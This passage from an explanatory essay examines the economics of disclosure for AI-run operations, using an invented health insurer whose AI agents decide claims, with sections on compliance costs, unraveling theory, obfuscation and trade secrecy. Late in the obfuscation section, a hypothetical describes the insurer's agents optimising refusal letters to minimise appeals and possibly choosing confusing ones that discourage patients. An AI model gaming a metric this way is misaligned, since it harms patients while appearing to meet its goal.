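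People disputed the Commission's figures partly because they disagreed about what owners would do anyway. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller's rival estimate for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the cost of a quality management system, which takes hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left it out because they believed most companies that make AI already had one, and thought including it would be misleading. The two sides could have agreed on the price of every item and still reached very different totals. Likewise, the insurer already keeps logs and tests its agents for its own purposes, so only the extra work of explaining them to outsiders belongs in the 2 million.

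Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had ignored a further cost, the risk that small companies would not invest in AI at all because compliance was too expensive. If so, nobody would receive the value of the abandoned projects. The loss would fall mainly on small firms, because much of the work of documenting a system costs about the same however many claims it handles.

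Later estimates differ widely. In its published planning figures, the company Bauer Group expects technical documentation to take 80 to 160 of the 268 to 536 hours needed for a high-risk system. At the €120 an hour that its other figures imply, the documentation would cost €9,600 to €19,200. Bauer expects documentation to take only 30 to 60 hours if the product already complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. SoftwareSeni's *Technology Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance* puts technical documentation at €30,000 to €60,000, plus €15,000 to €25,000 a year for updates. This is a vendor's estimate, but it is the one that prices updates separately. By its figures, keeping the documents current for two or three years costs about as much as writing them.

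These are all forecasts. According to a 2025 European Commission proposal to amend the Act, most of the rules on high-risk systems, including those on documentation and transparency, would apply only from August 2026 or August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 then moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies may have spent money preparing, but nobody can yet have measured the cost of complying with them.

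Documenting five systems would cost €300,000 even at SoftwareSeni's upper figure, so the invented cost of 2 million looks high, although technical documents for an authority are not the same as an account that patients can follow. The insurer in the example would lose 8 million even if the explanation cost nothing, so cheaper explanations alone would not persuade it to publish.

The owner can also often explain its operation for less than outsiders would spend working it out. Smith describes Douglas Diamond's 1985 model, in which investors each pay to discover the same facts about a company. The company could provide those facts once at a much lower cost. Similarly, patients' lawyers, reporters and researchers duplicate one another's work when they separately piece together an insurer's rules from refusal letters. Each hour that a published account saves them is a social gain that offsets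 part of the 2 million spent preparing it.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured the whole gap for an AI-run operation, and research on financial reporting shows why that would be difficult. In *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) reviewed the evidence on rules that make companies publish their accounts. They found many studies of the effects on individual companies but very little evidence on externalities, which are central to the economic case for such rules. They concluded that researchers were still far from being able to quantify and compare the costs and benefits.

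An externality from disclosure is hard to measure because it can also affect the companies used for comparison. A researcher would normally compare companies that have to disclose with similar companies that do not. If insurers with published error rates make patients and regulators more alert to errors everywhere, insurers that don't publish theirs may improve as well. The study would then find little difference between the two groups, and it would understate the benefit most where the benefit had spread furthest. The researcher would need another group that the disclosure had not affected. Governments also often pass disclosure rules after a scandal, when companies are already changing their behaviour for other reasons, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate.

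In the insurer's table, the owner's losses are the easiest figures to measure. The insurer can add up the hours its staff spend on the account, and it could estimate the repayments by checking a sample of old refusals. It could reasonably guess how much business it would lose to copying, though not how much of that loss would be a transfer. The 9 million that decides the matter is spread among patients, employers and regulators, and none of them keeps a record of an illness treated on time or a bad insurer avoided. A public debate that relies on measured costs will therefore tend to favour the owner.

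Even with better data, someone would still have to decide how to weigh a loss to shareholders against a gain to patients, as Leuz and Wysocki point out. In the insurer's table, a million counts the same whoever receives it.

Economists disagree about what to do while the figures are missing. An article in ProMarket repeats the argument that a market failure does not by itself justify regulation, because regulation fails too. The imperfect market should be compared with imperfect regulation, but there is little evidence comparing the two, even for financial reporting.

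Fox and Romano drew opposite conclusions from this lack of evidence. Romano would have dropped mandatory disclosure unless studies showed a net gain. Fox would have kept it unless studies showed a net loss, partly because he thought that whoever wants a change should have to justify it. That principle favoured disclosure for American companies, which had been under disclosure rules since the 1930s, but it favours leaving the owners of AI-run operations alone, since the main European duties have not yet started. Fox thought the principle especially justified for securities rules because the theoretical case for a market failure was strong and the existing rules were widely admired. Rules for AI-run operations have no such record yet, so only the theoretical case can apply to them. For the insurer, that case is strong on costs, because repayments are plainly transfers, and weaker on benefits,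 where it depends on how much outsiders do with what they learn.

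## Why does silence not give a firm away?

The insurer in the invented example kept its rules secret because publishing them would have cost it 10 million. That calculation assumed that it would lose nothing by staying silent. Suppose employers choosing health plans for their staff notice that one insurer publishes its rate of wrongful refusals and another does not. If they conclude that the silent insurer has something to hide, it will lose business, and it may decide to publish even though no law requires it. Economists call this prediction unraveling, and it is the best argument for leaving disclosure to the market.

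### The box of apples

The argument addresses an older concern, the lemons problem. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they all sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have a strong reason to keep quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed why keeping quiet may not work.

In his example a seller offers a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest number his statement allows, so the seller does best by telling them the exact number.

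Grossman thought the result was fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because a good seller will always want to stand out from the bad ones. He found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading him. The argument requires a law against lying, or a guarantee that lets the buyer return the goods if the seller's statement proves false, but it doesn't require a law that forces sellers to disclose information.

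Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal any of several facts about his product but not misstate them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to reveal must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives makes estimates that are right on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can never be too high, so the salesman has hidden nothing that would change the buyer's estimate. Milgrom intended the model to cover a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator as well, so in principle an insurer applying for a licence would be in the same position as the apple seller.

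*Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1984) applies this reasoning to companies that sell shares. Investors will assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out and pay less for its shares, so a company that wants their money has to tell them about itself. On this view the market already rewards disclosure, and making it compulsory has to be justified in some other way, such as by benefits to people who are not buying the shares.

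Companies disclose less fully than the apple seller does. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that voluntary nutrition labels tend to appear on healthier foods and are often missing from others. Developers of AI models score well below the maximum on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they publish. These facts alone do not refute the theory. If shoppers know that unlabelled foods are usually the unhealthy ones, they can infer what they need to know from the missing label.

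### When disclosure costs something

Grossman's result depends on disclosure costing almost nothing. To see what happens when it costs more, suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Buyers know this and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality at a cost of c.

If every firm were silent, buyers would expect average quality and pay 0.5. Suppose the cost of disclosing, c, is 0.1. Any firm with quality above 0.6 would gain by disclosing, since it would receive more than 0.5 after paying the cost. Buyers would then know that the silent firms have quality between 0 and 0.6, and would pay them only 0.3. Firms above 0.4 would now gain by disclosing, which would lower the price for the rest to 0.2, and so on.

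The process stops at a quality threshold t, where a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If it discloses, it receives t − c, where c is the cost of disclosure. If it stays silent, buyers assume it has the average quality of silent firms and pay t/2. Setting t − c = t/2 gives t = 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 only the worst fifth of firms stay silent. They sell at their true average quality, 0.1. If disclosure is free, the threshold falls to 0 and every firm discloses, as in the apple example.

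This result supports trust in the market, because even when disclosure has a cost, four firms in five reveal their quality and buyers judge the remaining fifth correctly as a group. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) even shows that firms may disclose more than is best for society.

In the example, the average firm receives 0.5 before anyone discloses. Afterwards the top four fifths receive 0.6 on average and the bottom fifth 0.1, so the overall average is still 0.5. The good firms' gain comes entirely from the bad ones. Buyers get the same goods as before and pay the same in total. But four firms in five have each spent 0.1 to prove their quality, so firms as a group would be better off if nobody could disclose.

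Jovanovic's result depends on two features that the insurer's case lacks. In the example, information only changes prices, but the insurer would also make fewer errors if it published its rules. Disclosure in the example also causes a real loss to society, whereas most of the insurer's losses were transfers. The insurer's silence could therefore be wasteful, even though firms in the model have too strong a reason to disclose.

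### When the harm falls on someone else

Buyers pay the full value of the quality they expect if they benefit from it themselves, as assumed so far, but often someone else benefits. An employer buys a health plan, for example, but a wrongful refusal hurts an employee or her child. The employer cares to some extent, because unhappy staff complain or leave, but will pay less to prevent the refusal than preventing it is worth to the family.

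Let quality now measure how well a firm avoids harming people other than the buyer, and let w be the weight that buyers give to it. If w is 0.2, a buyer pays a fifth of what the protection is worth to the people it protects. A firm at the threshold receives the same whether it discloses (wt − c) or stays silent (wt/2), so t = 2c/w. With the same cost of 0.1 as before, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1, and nobody discloses. Even the best firm would receive 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from disclosing, the same as it gets by staying silent.

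| Share of firms that stay silent | Cost 0.02 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers give quality its full weight (w = 1) | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| Buyers give it half weight (w = 0.5) | 8% | 40% | 100% |
| Buyers give it a fifth of its weight (w = 0.2) | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In this version of the model, buyers know the cost of disclosure, draw the right conclusion from silence and pay a price that reflects it. However, they do not care enough to move the price much. Teaching buyers to be more suspicious would therefore not help, but lowering the cost of disclosure would, as the first column of the table shows.

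The model also suggests that a firm will disclose selectively. The insurer will advertise its premiums and its list of hospitals, which employers care about directly, and leave out its rate of wrongful refusals. An employer who sees a detailed brochure may think the insurer is open, even though it has disclosed only what helps it sell. A public agency that checks benefit claims has no buyers, so it has no price that could fall when it stays silent.

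For some AI-run operations, the weight w will not be small. A bank that rents a fraud-detection system bears most of the losses when the system misses fraud, so it will want proof that the system catches it. But the bank has less reason to ask how many honest customers the system locks out of their accounts. Unraveling may therefore reveal how well the system catches fraud but not how often it locks out honest customers, even though the vendor could prove both from the same test.

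### Silence with an innocent explanation

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) models a manager whose company loses value if he publishes news about it, for example because competitors use the news. Accountants call this loss a proprietary cost. It works like c in the model above, so the threshold for publishing rises with it. When the manager stays silent, investors cannot tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the loss.

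This uncertainty protects bad firms. If a disclosure that rivals can exploit costs 0.25 instead of 0.1, half of all firms stay silent, and buyers pay the silent ones 0.25. A firm of quality 0.1, which sold at 0.1 before, now sells at 0.25. It gains because better firms have a good reason to stay silent, and it can give the same reason. When an insurer refuses to publish its rules because rivals would copy them, the claim may be true, but it also protects an insurer whose rules are indefensible.

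Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found that firms may stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing, because investors are not sure whether the manager has any news to disclose. The apple buyer could not attribute the seller's silence to a lack of news, because he knew the seller had counted the apples.

Suppose, in the same model, that disclosure is free, but only three firms in four know their own quality, and a firm that does not know cannot prove that it doesn't. Firms that know their quality disclose it if it is above a threshold t, which equals the price buyers pay a silent firm. If p is the share of firms that know, t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p. For p = 0.75, that gives (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. Half of all firms then stay silent. Half of those do not know their quality, and the other half know that it is below the threshold, but buyers cannot tell the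 two groups apart.

An insurer could use this excuse by saying that it has never measured its rate of wrongful refusals. Automation should make that less convincing, because AI agents leave records that the company could count. If buyers believed that 96% of firms knew their quality, only a fifth would be silent. But a company may not have read its own records. OpenAI had the Medicare access in its files for weeks before finding it, so outsiders cannot dismiss a firm's claim that it did not know.

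Milgrom noticed this gap in his own model, which lets the buyer verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that a better model would make the number of facts the salesman holds uncertain. For most AI-run operations, nobody outside can check such a statement. An auditor might come close if the insurer let them read its internal test results as well as the figures it chose to publish.

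### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's seller could not lie because anyone could easily check his statements, for example by counting apples or weighing a diamond. But Grossman noted that a third party cannot test a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and that proving it in detail might mean giving the patient years of medical training. A bad doctor can make the same claim just as easily, so sensible patients ignore it, and the good doctor cannot stand out.

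Many of the things outsiders want to know about an AI-run operation are hard to verify, more like a doctor's skill than a number of apples. Any insurer can claim that "our agents treat every patient fairly." Someone with access to the records can check the claim that "patients overturned 4% of our refusals on appeal," but that figure leaves out the patients who gave up, so an insurer with a long and confusing appeals process might have an excellent one.

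Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty. A buyer cannot judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the maker can promise to pay if it does. That promise would be expensive for a maker of bad cars. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers conclude that it is trying to mislead them, and Grossman shows that full warranties can then replace disclosure.

An insurer could similarly promise to pay a patient a fixed sum whenever an independent reviewer overturned a refusal. This would be more informative than a slogan. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas the chance of a successful appeal also depends on how easy the insurer makes it to appeal. A patient may also never learn that a refusal was wrong, while a car's owner knows when it has broken down.

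### Buyers who do not draw the conclusion

The theory also requires buyers to notice what a seller left out, work out why, and lower their estimate by the right amount. Milgrom considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium of that model, the salesman reports as many of his most favourable facts as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An insurer with twenty performance measures, whose customers can absorb only five, would publish its best five. Customers would correctly infer that the other fifteen were no better than the worst of the five, but they could not tell whether any of them was terrible.

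Buyers who are too trusting cause a bigger problem. If buyers in the model with a disclosure cost of 0.1 adjust only halfway, they value a silent firm midway between the average of all firms, 0.5, and the true average of the silent ones, t/2. The threshold then satisfies t − 0.1 = 0.25 + t/4, so t is about 0.47. Nearly half of all firms stay silent instead of a fifth, and buyers pay them about 0.37 for goods worth 0.23 on average. Even if disclosure were free, a third of firms would stay silent.

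Laboratory evidence suggests that people often fail to treat silence as a bad sign. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender held private information and could reveal or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on what the sender had revealed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The experimenters also asked players what they believed, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders revealed nothing.

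The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so in line with those beliefs. They had correctly judged that receivers would let them get away with silence, rather than misunderstanding the theory. This explains corporate silence better than managers' ignorance does, because a firm that studies its customers would discover the same thing.

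The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback, so experience might correct this. A company that buys the same software every month and sees how it performs will learn to treat a missing figure as a warning, but employers and patients get fewer chances to learn.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose among AI systems when some are bad. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for each correct answer. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own.

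Different groups faced three, six or nine bad systems out of ten. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. A smaller group of 30, all facing nine bad systems, saw the accuracy score and a second score for training data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

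The accuracy score did not make people use AI significantly more or less often, but it helped them avoid bad systems. It cut the odds of handing a decision to a bad system by about 90% when three systems in ten were bad, by about 60% when six were, and by slightly more than half when nine were. Earnings for ten decisions, out of a possible 300 coins, rose by 36 coins when three systems were bad and by 24 when six were. When nine were bad, they rose by 8 coins, which could easily have been chance.

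These results support part of the market argument, since ordinary people used an incomplete fact sensibly. But the experiment provides little evidence about unraveling, because the researchers decided what each group saw. No seller chose to hide the data-quality score, so participants had no reason to read its absence as bad news. Prices were also fixed, so a seller could not have earned more by revealing that its system was good.

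People who saw only the names learned little about the market, even though they found out after each decision whether it had been correct. Those facing three bad systems overestimated the number, and those facing six or nine underestimated it. Their estimates did not improve significantly over the experiment. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that people learn from feedback to distrust silence, but participants here did not learn how many systems were bad from 30 rounds of feedback. The two studies used different tasks, and in this one the AI systems were replaced after every round, so participants could not get to know any of them.

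The group with complete information fits the theory worst. These people could see which system was 90% accurate, yet they used it for only 57.7% of their decisions and earned 147 fewer coins on average than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. When buyers respond this weakly, a seller who proves that its system is good gets a smaller reward than the model assumes, which has the same effect as a lower w. Some firms that would have paid to prove their quality to fully responsive buyers will stay silent.

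Employers choosing a health plan have less to learn from than either group of participants. They choose perhaps once a year, and nobody tells them afterwards which of the insurer's refusals were wrong.

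## Do firms make their operations complicated on purpose?

A firm can keep outsiders ignorant without staying silent. Suppose the insurer's agents refuse back surgery to anyone who has not first tried six months of physiotherapy. The insurer could hide this rule by never publishing it, or bury it on page 140 of the policy, inside a definition of "appropriate care". Patients could in principle find the buried rule, and employers who distrust insurers that don't disclose their rules would see that this one had. Economists call it obfuscation when a firm makes a product, price or process harder to understand than it needs to be because the confusion is profitable.

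A disclosure law can force a firm to reveal facts, but the firm can obey it and still make those facts hard to find or understand. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, describe a credit card offer from the American bank Chase that charged no interest on debts transferred from other cards. A footnote stated that payments would go to those debts first, and the fine print let the bank allocate payments however suited it best. A customer who also shopped with the card could not pay off her purchases, which might carry a high interest rate, until she had repaid the transferred debt. The bank had disclosed all of this, but she had to read the footnote and the fine print together to work out what the offer would cost her.

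### Why an honest rival may not win

Gabaix and Laibson use an invented example about hotels to explain why a competitor may not expose such tricks and take the customers.

Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and each guest also spends $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost Hilton nothing. If no guest thinks about these extras when booking, competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, because Hilton's total income then just covers its costs. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton. Guests who understand the warning can avoid Hilton's extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, an inconvenience worth $10. Hilton then costs them $90, which is still less than Transparent. The campaign hurts Hilton and helps its guests but brings Transparent no business, a result Gabaix and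 Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

The result still holds when only some guests are inattentive, provided there are enough of them. Let α be the share of guests who ignore the extras, p the most a hotel can charge for them, and e the cost of avoiding them. A hotel that hides its prices can charge p, but only inattentive guests pay it, so the hotel earns an average of αp per guest. A hotel that discloses its prices can charge no more than e, since informed guests would otherwise avoid the extras, but it earns e from every guest. Hiding prices is more profitable when αp is greater than e. With the figures above, this requires more than half of guests to be inattentive.

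If 60% of guests are inattentive, hotels that hide their prices earn an average of $12 per guest on extras, and competition brings the room price down to $88.

| Total cost to the guest | Hotel that hides its extras | Open hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Guest who ignores the extras | $88 + $20 = $108 | $100 |
| Guest who plans ahead | $88 + $10 = $98 | $100 |

The guest who plans ahead knows that hidden prices are high, as the theory of unraveling predicts. She stays at the hotel anyway because the inattentive guests subsidise her room. Those guests would save $8 by switching, but they don't because they compare only the advertised prices, $88 and $100. Most of the effect is a transfer between guests. The loss to society is the effort, worth $10, that each careful guest makes to avoid something that costs the hotel nothing to provide. This loss averages $4 across all guests.

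Most buyers may well be inattentive. Gabaix and Laibson cite a British survey in which half of respondents had no information about what their own bank charged for common services, and a study in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

The same thing could happen in insurance. Suppose one insurer keeps its premium low by refusing some valid claims, knowing that most patients won't appeal. A buyer who knows this can take the cheap policy and appeal if a claim is refused. If an honest insurer with a higher premium explains how the refusals work, it may only teach people to buy its rival's policy and appeal. But this argument depends on appeals being fairly easy. Someone recovering from an operation may find an appeal so exhausting that she would rather pay the higher premium, and then the honest insurer gains by explaining. So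 a rival has more reason to expose an insurer whose appeals are exhausting than one whose appeals are only tedious.

### Wasting the customer's time

Firms can profit from confusion even when every buyer is rational. *A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) describes a market where several firms sell the same good. Some shoppers know all the prices. The others have to spend time at each firm to learn its price, and they can't tell how long that will take until they visit. A firm can make it take longer, for example with a long sales talk or a complicated list of fees.

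The model's only unusual assumption is that each extra hour of shopping is slightly more unpleasant than the last. Suppose a shopper has just heard the highest price that any firm charges and is undecided between paying it and trying one more firm. A firm that charged slightly more would normally lose her, but if it also wastes a little more of her time, another visit would be more unpleasant, so she pays. Every firm can do this, so the highest price rises until it reaches what a monopolist would charge. A monopolist would have no reason to waste her time, since she has nowhere else to go, so in this model competition causes the obfuscation.

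Ellison and Wolitzky also show that if the unavoidable part of shopping gets faster, firms add delays of their own and prices stay the same. They doubt that the effect is this complete in practice, but it is a reason for caution about the hope that AI will solve the problem by reading policies for people. If patients start using AI models to compare insurance contracts, insurers may write contracts that are harder to compare.

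In the model in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009), complicated prices stop some buyers from learning which firm is cheapest. Firms add more complexity as competition increases, because a firm with many rivals is unlikely to be the cheapest and win the informed buyers, so it depends more on the uninformed ones.

Laboratory tests support only part of this. *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets* (Beckett, 2024) reports two experiments by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in which people traded in simple markets. Some sellers had to state a single price, while others could split it into as many as eight or sixteen parts that buyers had to add up. According to the CFPB, buyers paid more on average when sellers could use complex prices. More competition generally reduced the harm without removing it, a more favorable result for competition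 than Carlin's model predicts. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* tested that model directly by letting sellers use tariffs of one, two or three parts. Sellers with high prices chose complicated tariffs more often than sellers with low prices when a computer played the buyers according to the model, but the evidence was weaker with human buyers.

The models leave out one way real buyers may resist complexity. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, point out that people tend to choose among the options they can compare most easily, so a seller with a needlessly odd tariff would lose customers. This pressure on sellers is strongest where a common format already exists. Buyers could compare insurers on premiums, but insurers have no shared way of counting wrongful refusals, so an odd method would not stand out.

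### The one-dollar memory module

The best field evidence comes from Pricewatch, a website that listed computer parts from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded its listings for computer memory every hour for a year from May 2000. They matched these with sales and cost data from a firm that ran two of the shops listed there, each selling low-, medium- and high-quality memory modules.

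For the cheapest modules, the site produced the strong price competition economists had hoped the internet would bring. In the main category, a price 1% higher cut a shop's sales by more than a fifth, and falling from first to seventh place on the list cut them by 83%.

The shops fought back. At first, Pricewatch ranked products by price, excluding shipping, so some shops advertised a module for $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch then required them to offer standard shipping for no more than $11, and one shop warned that orders sent this way might take two weeks to arrive. Other shops gave no warranty on the cheapest module and charged 20% for returns, or made the advertised price so hard to find on their sites that Ellison and Ellison sometimes could not find it. One sent buyers to a page with several upgrades already selected.

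The cheap module served mainly to attract customers to the better ones. When the firm dropped from first to seventh place on the list, the drop also cut its sales of the best modules by 51%, although the list did not show their prices. The firm's margin was between −2.5% and 4.3% on low-quality modules, depending on the category, and between 24% and 27% on the best ones. Its overall margin was about 12%, whereas a standard formula for a single product predicted only 3% to 6%, given how sensitive customers were to price.

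That comparison does not prove that confusion caused the whole difference, because nobody observed the same market without obfuscation. Ellison and Ellison also find a second mechanism that does not depend on confusion. A shop that cut its advertised price attracted mostly bargain hunters, who did not buy the better modules. When one of the firm's sites came first on a list for larger modules, 63% of its sales were low-quality modules, compared with 35% when it came tenth. Price cuts therefore attracted the least profitable customers, which discouraged shops from cutting prices further.

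A shop that offered a decent module on fair terms would have appeared far down the list, below dozens of cheaper offers. An insurer listed that far down might explain its claims process very well, but few people would see the explanation.

### Investments that few savers could work out

Banks in Europe sell savers products whose return depends on a formula, such as a fixed payment if a share index stays above a certain level. Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, analysed the text of the formulas for 55,000 such products issued between 2002 and 2010. They measured each formula's complexity and each product's risk and headline rate, which is the return it offered in the best case.

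The 2016 version of *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée) reports that products became more complex over the study period, and that those with more complex formulas advertised higher rates and carried more risk. As ordinary interest rates fell, the gap between them and the advertised rates widened. An earlier draft (Célérier and Vallée, 2015) reports that banks earned more on the complex products with high advertised rates and that buyers later did worse with them.

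These are correlations, and a bank could charge more for a complicated product because customers value what it does. The poor performance counts against that explanation, though it may partly reflect bad luck in a period that included a financial crisis. But complicated formulas can also help people. Célérier, Sodini and Vallée (2023), in *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?*, studied Swedish products that guaranteed savers their capital. Households that had been the most cautious gained the most in expected returns, apparently because the guarantee persuaded them to take some risk. An outsider reading only the formulas could not have told which products would serve buyers well.

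### What carries over to AI

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns prices and financial products. None of these studies examined an AI-run operation, and a claims process differs from a price. A price is one number that a buyer could work out with enough effort, whereas an insurer may not know its own rate of wrongful refusals. The models also rest on the assumption that confused people are customers who could go elsewhere, which a person claiming a state benefit cannot do.

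The closest argument about AI itself is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to using black boxes, models whose workings people cannot follow, for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She says companies should build models that people can understand from the start, because trying to explain a black box afterwards tends to keep bad practices going. She also argues that sellers profit from black boxes even where simple models would predict as well. Her example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. She argues that a few rules based mainly on age and criminal record predict new arrests about as accurately, but a company can hardly sell courts such simple rules.

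This incentive applies to companies that sell models. An insurer that builds its own fraud detector earns nothing from making it hard to read, and would probably find a simple model cheaper to check. It gains only if the model confuses patients and regulators but not its own staff. Rudin argues that the incentive exists but does not measure how often it determines which model a company builds. Engineers may choose a complicated model out of habit, or because it performed slightly better in a test.

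Of the uses of AI, personalised pricing comes closest to the markets that economists have studied. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, published early findings on companies that sell tools for setting prices from data about individual shoppers, such as their location or browsing history. They described what the tools could do but did not measure their effect on what shoppers paid. Later that year consumer groups asked several hundred volunteers to look up the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery service, at the same time. The volunteers saw different prices for the same item from the same shop, and Instacart soon ended its price tests. This was closer to hiding information than to burying it in detail, because a shopper who sees only her own price cannot discover the difference, however carefully she reads.

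New York responded to such practices with a law, in effect since November 2025, that requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The notice is short and clear, but customers still don't know which data the seller used or whether they are paying more than their neighbours. If most sellers display the same notice, it won't help customers choose between them either.

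Long disclosures may become more common because AI makes them quick to write. The insurer could have a model write 300 accurate pages on its claims agents in an afternoon, with the figure for overturned refusals in an appendix. Readers can use AI to search the document, but they will find the figure only if they think to ask about it and the insurer included it.

An AI-run operation could also become confusing without any manager intending it. Suppose the insurer tells its agents to reduce the cost of appeals. They try several versions of the refusal letter and keep the one that leads to the fewest appeals. That letter may explain the decision best, so that patients with weak cases see why they would lose, or it may confuse patients and leave them too discouraged to continue. Counting appeals cannot distinguish the two, so the agents could choose a confusing letter while doing what the insurer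 asked.

### Telling useful complexity from confusion

Some complexity is necessary to do the job well. Chioveanu, who models complicated pricing, notes that complexity can be a harmless by-product of an inherently complicated product. An agent that reads doctors' handwritten notes needs a large model. But a short list of rules might do as well as a large model at calculating a fraud score from a claim's amount, date and treatment code.

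An auditor with access to old claims could test whether the complicated model is more accurate than a simple one. She could train a simple model on the same records, run both on claims not used to train either, and compare their errors. If the simple model did as well, the insurer could not justify the complicated one on grounds of accuracy. If it did worse, the difference would show what patients and the insurer would lose by switching. The test would not show why the insurer chose the complicated model, but a regulator who wants a readable one does not need to prove a motive.

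Outsiders without access can look at which parts of an operation are difficult to judge whether the firm complicated them on purpose. Gabaix and Laibson found that the cost of printing was more clicks away from a Hewlett-Packard printer's home page than any other information about the printer. The company had no technical reason to put it there. If an insurer sells a policy in five minutes on a phone but accepts appeals only by post, on a twelve-page form, its technology does not explain the difference. Appeals need medical evidence that sales do not, so the fairest comparison is with another insurer's appeals.

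Comparing firms can also help show whether complexity is deliberate. In a version of Ellison and Wolitzky's model where obfuscation costs the firm something, firms with the highest margins obfuscate most and firms with the lowest don't do it at all. If insurers with the most complicated appeals also had the most refusals overturned by independent reviewers, the complexity probably wouldn't be serving patients. If they had the fewest overturned, the extra steps might be catching mistakes.

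How a firm responds when a regulator simplifies one part of a process can also suggest whether the complexity is deliberate. After Pricewatch capped shipping charges, some shops left the shipping column blank or reported a range of charges, and the site had to change its rules again. An insurer that had to shorten its appeal form and then started asking for a second medical report would be doing much the same thing. Anyone who had kept the old forms could see the dates of both changes.

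## What does trade secrecy protect, and from whom?

When an outsider asks the insurer how its AI agents decide claims, the insurer can reply that the information is a trade secret. Courts and agencies may then decline to order disclosure.

Under US federal law and California law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value because others do not know it, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A 2016 EU directive uses much the same definition. Reasonable steps include making employees sign confidentiality agreements and giving them access only to the files they need.

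The insurer's fraud-detection model would probably pass this test. Its rate of wrongful refusals is a harder case. The insurer guards the figure and would lose customers if it came out, but a rival could not use it to build a better claims process. If "economic value" included the value of avoiding embarrassment, almost any damaging fact a company kept to itself would be a trade secret.

### Protection from rivals

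Cofone and Strandburg give two justifications for trade secret law. It encourages innovation by stopping competitors from free-riding, or copying a new method without paying to develop it. It also deters misappropriation, such as theft or breach of confidence. The second justification doesn't apply to disclosure rules, because a regulator who demands a record under a statute has not misappropriated it. A company that refuses to disclose on trade secret grounds therefore has to argue that disclosure would let competitors free-ride.

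Patients, judges and insurance regulators do not run insurance companies, so they cannot free-ride on an insurer's methods. They might pass the information to someone who can, which justifies limits on how it is shared, such as showing it to a judge in private, but not withholding it from them altogether. Congress accepted this in 2016. The statute that created a federal right to sue over trade secrets also protects employees who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

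Trade secrets have no expiry date, but a rival may lawfully discover one by taking a product apart or inventing the same thing independently. Cofone and Strandburg explain that the time this takes should roughly correspond to what the innovation cost, so more expensive inventions get longer head starts.

Neither limit applies to an operation that a company runs in-house. A rival cannot buy the insurer's claims process and take it apart. The process sends thousands of decisions, each to a different patient, so only the insurer sees them all. OpenAI's rivals, by contrast, can buy access to its models and study the answers, which helps explain why the company hid o1's raw reasoning.

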